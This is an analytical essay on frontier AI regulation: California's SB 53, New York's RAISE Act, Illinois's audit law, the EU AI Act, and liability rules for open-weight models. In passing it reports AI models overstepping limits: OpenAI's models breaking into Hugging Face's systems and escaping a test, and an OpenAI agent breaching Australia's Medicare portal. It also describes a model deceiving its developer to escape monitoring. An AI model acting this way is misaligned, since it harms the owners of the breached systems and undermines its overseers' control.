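Three US states have passed laws on what large AI developers must publish and report, while the bills that would let officials block a model are still before Congress. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The European Union (EU) has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and developers can meet many of the requirements whether or not they publish their models' weights.

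### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains such a model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it, report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

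A developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and secures its model weights. The company must summarise its risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment of models it uses internally.

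New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions. The main differences are a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office that can write more detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA), which adds a yearly outside audit. Advocates had wanted audits in the other two laws but didn't get them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

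| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. California's penalty clause also applies only to large developers. SB 53 would require a small company or university that trained a frontier model to publish a transparency report, but it sets no fine for failing to do so.

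The computation threshold probably excludes many open-weight models. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek says the model uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. DeepSeek built R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, on V3. Newer models such as Kimi K3 are larger and may be closer to the threshold, but a state that wants reports on the leading open models can't assume that its law covers them.

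Other states may copy California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. That would spread the rules among American companies without a federal law, but it wouldn't affect a developer whose models fall below the threshold.

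### Duties that suit open developers

An open developer can write a safety plan as easily as a closed one. Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so an open developer has to publish its transparency report by the time it uploads the weights. It can put the required information in a model card, the descriptive page that usually accompanies a model on Hugging Face. The plan's security section covers only "unreleased" weights, which makes sense for a company that intends to publish them later. Open developers can also protect whistleblowers, and they can report on internal use because they too use their models before release.

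California's SB 53 left out a shutdown requirement, the duty most likely to exclude open models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the requirement was in an earlier bill, SB 1047, and that critics had called it a barrier to open-source development.

Incident reporting fits open developers less well. SB 53 requires a developer to report only the incidents it discovers, and doesn't expressly require it to monitor users. A closed developer can find incidents in its logs, but an open developer mostly has to wait for a victim, a host or a journalist to tell it about them, so it could comply fully and report almost nothing. The law also covers only incidents that concern the developer's own models, and it is unclear whether those include versions fine-tuned by someone else.

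This could distort the evidence the law is supposed to produce. Suppose a closed model and an open one each cause 20 incidents, but the closed developer discovers 12 and the open developer discovers two. Officials might conclude that the closed model is six times as dangerous. The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures from 2027, but they will be anonymous and combined, so outside researchers may be unable to correct for the difference in discovery rates. SB 53 also lets the public report incidents, which may help with open models if hosts and victims know they can.

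### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act normally requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source developer is exempt from the first two requirements if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. It still has to adopt the copyright policy and publish the training data summary, even if it doesn't release the data itself.

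The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them, and track and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of California's, but by the estimate above DeepSeek V3 used only a third of that amount. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

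A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission counts a paid commercial licence as charging, but not support that users are free to refuse. Licences that restrict large users don't qualify as open source either. Meta's licence wouldn't qualify because of its clause on companies with more than 700 million users, and Kimi K3's probably wouldn't because it requires bigger companies to sign a separate agreement before selling access. This seems sensible, because a company that can negotiate contracts with its largest customers can also send them documentation.

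Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Those duties cover only the modification. For DeepSeek V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning V3 on 300 million tokens, as much text as *Deep Ignorance* used to attack its filtered models, would take less than one sixteen-thousandth of that. The threshold spares thousands of hobbyists and small companies from paperwork, but removing a model's safeguards also takes far less computation than the threshold.

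The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine model developers until 2 August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. California has begun to use its powers, but European enforcement is still mostly a threat. By early December the Commission had been able to fine developers for only four months, which is a short time to investigate a company and fine it.

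### Enforcement in California

In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model, but the group said OpenAI hadn't done so for its new Astra models. SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking its own plan, so the group could base its complaint on comparing OpenAI's promises with its publications, without access to the company's internal information.

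California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had meanwhile opened a formal investigation into the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI for more information. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

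In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also alleges that the company made deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The suit includes a public nuisance claim, which is a much older kind of claim than anything in SB 53 and isn't subject to SB 53's $1 million limit. The evidence that disclosure laws give prosecutors to use under other laws may matter more than the disclosure laws' own fines.

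Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked the state in August for a stronger law, after opposing the original bill. OpenAI had a commercial reason to support state rules that its competitors would also have to follow, but its request weakens the claim that leading developers can't operate under such rules.

These cases all concern one closed developer whose models broke into another company's systems. They show that California is willing to pursue a large local company after a serious incident, but not how it would treat an open developer, especially one in Beijing.

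### Plans that promise little

SB 53 requires a company's safety plan to describe its approach to ten subjects but sets no standard for those approaches. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies by publishing a "barebones framework" that covers its practices in cursory, general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match its competitors. Musk has often warned publicly that superintelligent AI could end humanity, so it is hard to attribute the thin plan to a belief that the risks are trivial.

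The law may even encourage companies to make few specific commitments, because each one is a promise they could break, whereas a promise to "consider appropriate testing" can hardly be broken. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI partly because OpenAI had made specific commitments. Companies have reasons to promise more, such as reassuring customers and employees, but these reasons would exist without the law.

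Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning against a weak national law, but later events support its criticism. The Midas Project's complaint came from outsiders, and Bonta opened his investigation after a widely reported break-in.

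*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law's basic approach. Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, then builds up its ability to check it. The report accepts that California needs better evaluation and more information about serious incidents. On this view, a thin plan is tolerable in the first year because it at least shows officials which company to question. But officials then have to ask those questions, and SB 53 gives no agency the power to demand a better plan.

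### Who pays the auditor

A late version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it the unredacted documents it needs. The auditor reports whether the company has complied, and the company publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

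Bullock objects that the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. As with the self-certified auditors in Anthropic's draft bill, he expects competition to favour the least demanding auditors, until only the fear of lawsuits discourages companies from hiring one that approves everything. He considers the drafting good but thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to run such a technical programme for companies in other states.

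An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports his concern. Factories there hired their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the study, published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Measuring pollution is easier than judging a safety plan, so the same reform might achieve less with AI.

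Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, companies would still pay their auditors, but the Commerce Department would license them, as under the later FRONTIER Act. The department would also write rules on conflicts of interest and minimum requirements for audits. It could set a minimum quality for safety plans and model cards, which would deal with xAI's cursory plan. Future of Privacy Forum notes that officials could order an extra audit after an incident or a substantial change to a model.

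Bullock thinks this could work, but he notes that the draft doesn't clearly require a company to do anything if an auditor finds its precautions inadequate, although it would penalise the company for failing to hire one or hand over records. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. He considers this too large a concession as the draft stands, because courts would probably apply the override to more than the three frontier laws. If Congress passed the draft and the Commerce Department then wrote weak rules, the states couldn't make up for them.

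California has taken a more gradual approach. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), one state law, SB 813, will create government-approved auditors that companies can choose to use, and another, AB 1405, will require all AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September the governor told state agencies to speed up this work and to advise him on compulsory audits by 16 November.

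Yearly audits suit open models badly. If a developer releases an open model a month after one audit, the next audit will come 11 months after the public could first download the model. To treat open and closed developers equally in practice, an audit rule would have to require open developers to be audited shortly before each major release, which would cost them more.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach is a good test of incident reporting because OpenAI is a closed developer with a large staff and full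 access to its own agents' records.

California's and New York's deadlines both depend on what the developer has learned, so they would have helped only if OpenAI knew of the breach well before September. The gap was at least 63 days, from the last day of June to the first day of September. That is more than four times California's limit, but it doesn't show when OpenAI learned of the breach.

A bigger problem is that the breach probably wasn't a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law's definition covers four kinds of incident. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if somebody is hurt or killed. The third kind requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which is far beyond what happened in Australia. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could break into a health portal without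 deceiving its developer. New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't have changed the result, because New York uses nearly the same definition.

Even a report to California might not have reached the Australian government. Under SB 53, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law has no provision for sharing them with foreign governments or the victim.

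The federal draft would do somewhat better. Future of Privacy Forum points out that its definition doesn't require actual harm, so it might have covered the breach, although the developer would still have had 15 days. A more useful rule would require a developer to tell the system's owner, and an agency in the owner's country, soon after learning that its model had probably entered the system without permission. The number of reports should be manageable, since Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most from May or June. Companies would sometimes raise false alarms, and early reports could help attackers if they leaked, but the victim could start checking its systems months sooner.

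If the agent had run on downloaded weights, the developer probably wouldn't have known about the incident. The organisation operating the agent would have had the records, but the state laws put the duty to report on developers. Extending that duty to businesses that operate agents would cover accidents with both open and closed models, but it wouldn't help with criminal use, because criminals wouldn't report themselves.

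### What model cards leave out

For an open-weight model, the model card is often the only safety information that users get. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75% of the models had some safety-specific content. Only 21% had an acceptable use policy, a list of what users may not do with the model. More popular models weren't better documented. Meta's and Google's cards used safety terms comparatively often, while the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models used them less.

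In many of the cards, developers warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying how anyone tested it or what made it fail. That warning is little help to a hospital choosing between two models. Developers also rarely explain in the cards which other models shaped theirs, for example by supplying training data. If a developer trained its model on another model's answers, a business using it may inherit faults from a model it has never heard of.

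The study counted safety-related words, which is a rough measure. A card can mention biological weapons without describing any tests, so the quality of the information may be worse than the 75% figure suggests. Still, the count shows that voluntary practice is inconsistent and that downloads alone don't lead developers to explain more.

A separate policy that forbids some uses also conflicts with a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets people use a model for almost anything. About 61% of the models have permissive licences. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but releases most of the models under Apache 2.0, and neither the model cards nor the licences mention the policy. Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce rules that users had no notice of.

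They propose a standard safety card that lists a model's ancestors, how the developer trained its behaviour and how it performed in specific safety tests. They also propose standard use policies and licences that incorporate those policies. The card is the most promising part because an open developer can complete it before uploading the model, and it helps honest users, who are most likely to read it. A better licence would give developers stronger grounds to sue, but they would still have to find the person who broke it.

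Under SB 53, a model card can serve as a transparency report, so California could improve the cards by specifying what they must contain. But the law applies only to frontier models, and most of the 500 models are probably much smaller. Hugging Face could require a standard card from everyone who uploads a popular model, without waiting for legislation.

### Amending bills to fit open development

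Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that legislators often assume one company makes a product, distributes it and controls what happens afterwards. He wants people's duties to depend on what they know and control. He doesn't ask legislators to exempt open projects from regulation.

His example is AB 1043, a 2025 California law on children's ages. It requires the makers of operating systems to ask users their age when they set up an account, and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some versions have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people who had contributed a piece of code responsible for the finished product.

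After open-source groups complained, legislators revised the rules through a second bill, AB 1856. It covers complete consumer products instead of their components, and it excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater considers this a success, though he warns that such changes need technical and legal experts whom many open projects can't afford. Techdirt's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) criticises the bill for also extending the age rules to browsers and websites.

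Developers raised a comparable problem with the California AI Transparency Act, which concerns labels on AI-generated media. The Act requires a company to revoke the licence of anyone it knows has removed the labelling function from its system. GitHub, the code-hosting company, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs pointed out that open-source licences are meant to be permanent, so a developer that used one couldn't obey the Act. They asked for narrow amendments that would keep the Act's purpose.

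Slater's principle works well for these laws, but the exclusion in AB 1856 depends on the licence, which is only a rough guide to control. A rich company that gives its system away might qualify as easily as a group of volunteers, even if it also runs accounts and an app store. Copying that wording into a frontier AI law could excuse Alibaba or Amazon from tests and safety plans they could easily afford. The EU avoids this by denying its exemption to models with systemic risk. A state could do the same and excuse open developers only from duties they can't perform, such as reporting on copies they can't see.

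## Liability for harm

Safety plans and audits may prevent some harm, and people who suffer the rest can sue for damages. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Courts already hear claims about dangerous products and careless companies, so a legislature doesn't have to create an agency for this. But a claim does little good unless the victim can find someone to sue, a court has jurisdiction over that defendant, and the defendant can pay.

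### Negligence and strict liability

Most strangers who sued a developer today would have to prove **negligence**, a failure to take reasonable care. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for judging carelessness. In the form economists now use, leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would lower the probability of a loss, and L is the size of the loss.

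A company can't escape liability just by doing what its competitors do. In 1932 Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges that sank in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios either. A court could likewise treat a voluntary standard for testing AI as evidence of reasonable care, even if few developers followed it.

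Under **strict liability**, the victim has to prove that the defendant's activity or product caused the loss, but not that the defendant was careless. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over alleged defects in a chatbot app to go ahead. It remains unsettled whether a file of model weights is also a product.

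Negligence and strict liability can lead a developer to different decisions. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a $100 million loss, and a $300,000 safeguard would lower the chance to 0.4%. The safeguard prevents $600,000 of expected loss, more than its cost, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. With the safeguard, $400,000 of expected loss remains, which victims bear under negligence and the developer bears under strict liability.

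If releasing the model would earn the developer $600,000, then under a negligence rule it makes $300,000 after paying for the safeguard, so it releases the model. Under strict liability it expects to lose $100,000, so it holds the model back. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 that strict liability makes people consider whether to do something at all, as well as how carefully to do it.

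### A $100 million loss

Suppose a criminal alters a model so that it will plan attacks on industrial equipment, then uses it to break into a factory's control system and wreck $100 million of machinery. The factory's owner sues the developer for negligence.

If the model is closed, the criminal has probably altered it through the developer's fine-tuning service. The owner can argue that the developer should have foreseen such misuse and therefore owed a duty to the people it might harm. To prove a breach, the owner's lawyers can demand the developer's records to find out whether anyone checked the training examples or ignored a warning about the account. They have to act quickly if the developer normally keeps customers' data for only 30 days, as Anthropic does with Fable.

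The developer will reply that the criminal caused the damage. A deliberate crime can break the legal connection between one person's carelessness and another's loss, but often doesn't when the careless person was supposed to guard against that kind of crime. A hotel that gives a burglar a guest's room key can't put all the blame on the burglar. Developers check fine-tuning data largely to stop misuse, so one that checked carelessly might lose this argument.

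If the model is open, the criminal has downloaded it and removed the safeguards. The developer's last relevant act was to publish the weights, so the owner has to argue that publication was careless. The owner might argue, for example, that the developer should have tested what an attacker could make of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But others may have acted between publication and the crime, including whoever uploaded an altered version and the site that hosted it. And since the model ran on the criminal's computer, the owner may never find out which model it was.

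California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when women whose mothers had taken the drug DES couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court let them sue the main manufacturers and collect from each according to its share of the market. Judges might not extend the idea to AI developers, because their models differ from one another, while the pills were chemically alike.

Even if the owner identifies the model, the developer can argue that the criminal would otherwise have used a different one. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If several open models could have planned the attack, each developer could make this argument and nobody would pay. A legislature could rule out that defence, but developers would then pay for harm that their releases didn't increase.

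Liability also depends on the type of loss. If the attack had only closed the factory for a month, many American courts would reject a negligence claim for the lost profits because the attack damaged no property. For this reason, California's Supreme Court in 2019 rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak. Many cyberattacks cause the same kind of loss.

| | Can the owner find them? | Could they pay $100 million? | What could they have done? |
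|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Sometimes, through a closed developer's records | Almost never | Obeyed the law |
| Closed developer | Yes | The largest could | Checked the training examples and watched the account |
| Open developer | Usually, if the owner can identify the model | Amazon could, but most start-ups and universities couldn't | Tested altered versions, filtered the training data or withheld the weights |
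| Company running the model | Yes, if there was one | The largest could | Checked the customer and filtered requests |
| Factory owner | – | Bears whatever nobody else pays | Installed security updates |

A defendant's limited assets also weaken its incentive to be careful. A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million, however much damage its model does. The $300,000 safeguard in the earlier example lowers the start-up's expected payments from $50,000 to $20,000, so under either rule the start-up does better to skip it.

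It is less clear who could have prevented the attack at the lowest cost. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has asked whether companies in the AI industry should bear more responsibility if they are better able to identify and reduce risks. Suppose a $50,000 update would have protected the factory, while the developer would have had to spend $5 million. The update is cheaper if only one factory is at risk, but if the same model threatens 1,000 factories, updating them all costs $50 million and the developer's precaution is far cheaper. However, factories need most of those updates anyway to keep out other attackers. In most states, a court can divide the loss between a careless developer and a careless victim instead of placing it all on one.

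### Paying for every later modification

Some proposals would hold a developer responsible for altered copies of its model even if the developer wasn't careless. A template bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, treats frontier development as an "ultra-hazardous activity" if a model causes a catastrophe. A developer couldn't argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. Each frontier developer in the chain could be made to pay the victims in full, then recover part of the money from the others. A company that published weights would also be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions.

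Without limits like those, strict liability could amount to a ban on open release. Suppose people use 10,000 altered copies of a model, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a $100 million loss. The developer should expect to pay $1 million a year on average. If the chance is one in 10,000, the average rises to $100 million a year. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the developer can't reduce the number of copies or charge riskier users more. Amazon might accept the smaller figure, but a university probably couldn't, and few organisations would give a model away if they faced the larger one.

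Open developers also get little of the value they create. In the earlier example, suppose the $600,000 model would be worth another $5 million to people who downloaded it for free. Its benefits would far exceed the $700,000 cost of the safeguard and the remaining harm, but strict liability would still lead its developer to withhold it. A closed developer could charge customers for much of the $5 million and go ahead. Strict liability would therefore discourage open release more than closed release, even if both models were equally dangerous.

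Supporters of strict liability reply that a developer who creates an irreversible risk should bear its cost. The developer chooses when to give up control and knows more about the model than anyone else, while the factory's owner had no say. If the developer can't afford the expected damage, victims are in effect subsidising the release. A commentary published by LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, argues for holding developers liable even when nobody can prove they should have foreseen a specific dangerous ability. Developers, who understand the risks best, would then have to make sure their models were safe.

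This is a good argument for making open developers take more care before they publish, especially when a model can do something dangerous that no other available model can. It is a weaker argument for charging them for every later harm, because another model would often have caused the same harm, and strangers receive most of the benefits. The institute's limits deal with part of the problem. At $1 million a year, a five-year limit caps the expected cost at $5 million, which a company can at least plan for.

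Another approach is to hold whoever modifies a model responsible. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result. That works well when a hospital software company adapts a model and sells it, but it wouldn't help the factory's owner, who would have a valid claim but couldn't collect damages because the criminal who modified the model has no money.

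A law that transfers responsibility also has to specify how large a change triggers the transfer. The Future of Life Institute's separate model bill on product liability defines a "substantial alteration" partly by whether the change materially affects what the AI model can do. Unlike the EU's computation test, this definition could cover the removal of safeguards.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 would have made developers partly responsible for modified versions of their models. The state senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The final bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep these models, and most modified versions of them, from causing or materially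 enabling a "critical harm". One example was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, so the attack on the factory would have been too small to qualify.

Under the bill, the original developer would have stayed responsible until somebody else fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Removing the safeguards for $200 would have fallen far short of that threshold, so the original developer would have remained responsible. But the developer would have been liable only for failing to take reasonable care, which is a weaker standard than strict liability. Only the attorney general could have sued, for damages and for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations.

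*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, predicted that developers would keep their models closed because California's AI safety bill made them liable for other people's modifications without explaining which safeguards would be enough. LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reports similar complaints from open-source companies. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it was aimed only at huge models.

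Wiener was right that few open developers would have been covered in 2024, but the critics had found a real problem. Reasonable care with a closed model can mean monitoring accounts and fixing faults, but a court might decide that the only reasonable precaution with an open model was not to publish it. The developer wouldn't find that out until it was in court.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out the liability provisions. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Since SB 1047 never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have stopped Meta from publishing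 Llama.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

The idea returned to Congress in 2026. The strongest version is in the SAFE AI Act draft, which would also let officials block a model. Hashim and colleagues write that the draft would make developers "liable for unintended actions their models take against third-parties". The sponsors also want civil penalties, which usually go to the government, whereas damages go to the victim. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules.

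Critics of strict liability say it would drive developers away from open release. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business. For example, a developer that has to pay for a hospital's mistakes with its model may prefer to sell its own software to the hospital.

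How far this criticism applies to the SAFE AI Act draft depends on whose intent "unintended" refers to. If the word means unintended by the user, the draft wouldn't make the developer pay for the attack on the factory, because the criminal intended it. The draft would still cover accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test. If the word means unintended by the developer, the draft could cover almost every crime that people commit with a downloaded model.

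On the narrower reading, an open developer would still be liable for some accidents it couldn't prevent. Suppose a business downloads a model, connects it to the company's email and payment systems, and leaves it running unsupervised. If the model wrongly empties a supplier's account, the business could have prevented this by limiting the model's permissions, but the draft might make the developer pay. Congress could solve this by making the business liable first, and the developer liable only if the business had followed the developer's instructions.

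Even on the broad reading, the draft would affect open releases less than its critics say, because Chinese companies publish the leading open models and an American court would struggle to collect damages from them. But one large damages claim would threaten a start-up such as Reflection AI much more than Amazon, so the draft could reduce the number of American open models while leaving most of the risk from foreign ones in place.

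Other federal proposals are milder or less detailed. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan reports that in September, Senate negotiators were also considering a duty of care. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A duty of care suits open developers better than strict liability, provided Congress or a regulator explains what care means for a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released.

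### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, expressly including software and AI systems. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet used it in a case about an AI model. The victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect, but not that its maker was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume one that looks likely. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim merely because someone else's act contributed to the damage.

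The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a small model under an open licence is therefore exempt. If a company builds that model into a medical app and sells it, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the model. This puts the cost on someone who chose the model, could test it for that use and earns money from it.

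It is less clear whether the exemption covers large companies. Moonshot charges some businesses for using Kimi K3, which looks commercial. Alibaba gives away most Qwen models but also runs a cloud business that benefits from their popularity, and courts will have to decide whether that makes releasing the models a commercial activity. A free download doesn't settle the question, because the answer also depends on how the developer supplies the software.

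When a manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can sue the company that imported the product or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a distributor can be liable unless it identifies a responsible company, or its own supplier, within a month. For physical goods, this gives the victim someone in Europe to sue. The same is true when a European company sells a product based on Kimi, but not when someone in Europe downloads the weights directly from a Chinese site. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market also counts as its manufacturer. Gomes considers this a useful incentive for businesses, but points out that liability does little about non-commercial misuse.

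The factory's owner would get nothing under the directive, because only individuals can claim. They can recover for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. Workers hurt in the attack could sue, but they would have to show that the original model was defective, which would be hard if it became dangerous only after the criminal altered it.

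The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules. One gap is harm during testing. The product rules apply to what companies put on the market, so they may not cover an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory.

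### Hosts, tested models and insurance

A legislature could make **commercial hosts** liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. A company that runs an open model such as Kimi for paying customers can check who they are, add its own filters and keep logs. The largest hosts could also pay a $100 million judgment. Americans harmed by a foreign model could sue an American host in their own country. The rule would work best for models that need a rack of chips to run, because few criminals own that much hardware.

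Liability for hosts wouldn't reach a criminal who runs a small model on a laptop or uses a host abroad. A small host, like a small developer, could go bankrupt after one claim. If liability were strict, large hosts might stop offering open models and rent customers bare machines instead, which would leave nobody filtering requests. A duty to take specific precautions would give hosts less reason to do that.

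Another option is a **safe harbour**, which protects a developer from some claims if it meets certain conditions. According to VentureBeat, the RISE Act, a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give developers immunity from some lawsuits if they published a model card and other technical information. The U.S. Senate text limits this immunity to errors that occur when professionals use AI to serve their clients, and excludes fraud. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer with a suitable safety plan as complying if it accepted the EU's safety requirements or agreed to let a federal agency evaluate its frontier models.

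For open models, legal protection should depend on passing an independent worst-case test, since a model card doesn't make a model safer. A developer whose model passed would know before publication that it had taken enough care, an assurance SB 1047 never offered. But testers can miss a dangerous model, and full immunity would then leave its victims without compensation from the developer. It would be better for courts to presume that the developer had been careful, but let victims prove that it had hidden results or ignored later warnings.

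A safe harbour gives little incentive to developers that victims can't sue or collect from. Moonshot has no reason to pay for an American test to escape claims that American courts probably couldn't enforce, and a start-up with no assets has little to protect. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a product liability bill, would require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States. Victims would then know where to send a lawsuit, but they would still need assets to collect from. Small developers with assets to lose might be unable to afford the test unless the government paid for it.

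**Compulsory insurance** deals most directly with defendants who can't pay. In the earlier example, the start-up had no reason to buy the $300,000 safeguard because it could lose only $5 million. An insurer covering the full $100 million loss would have to charge at least $1 million without the safeguard but only $400,000 with it, so buying the safeguard would cut the premium by $600,000. But the safeguard and the premium together would cost at least $700,000, which is more than the $600,000 the model would earn. The start-up therefore wouldn't release the model, and neither would a wealthy company under strict liability.

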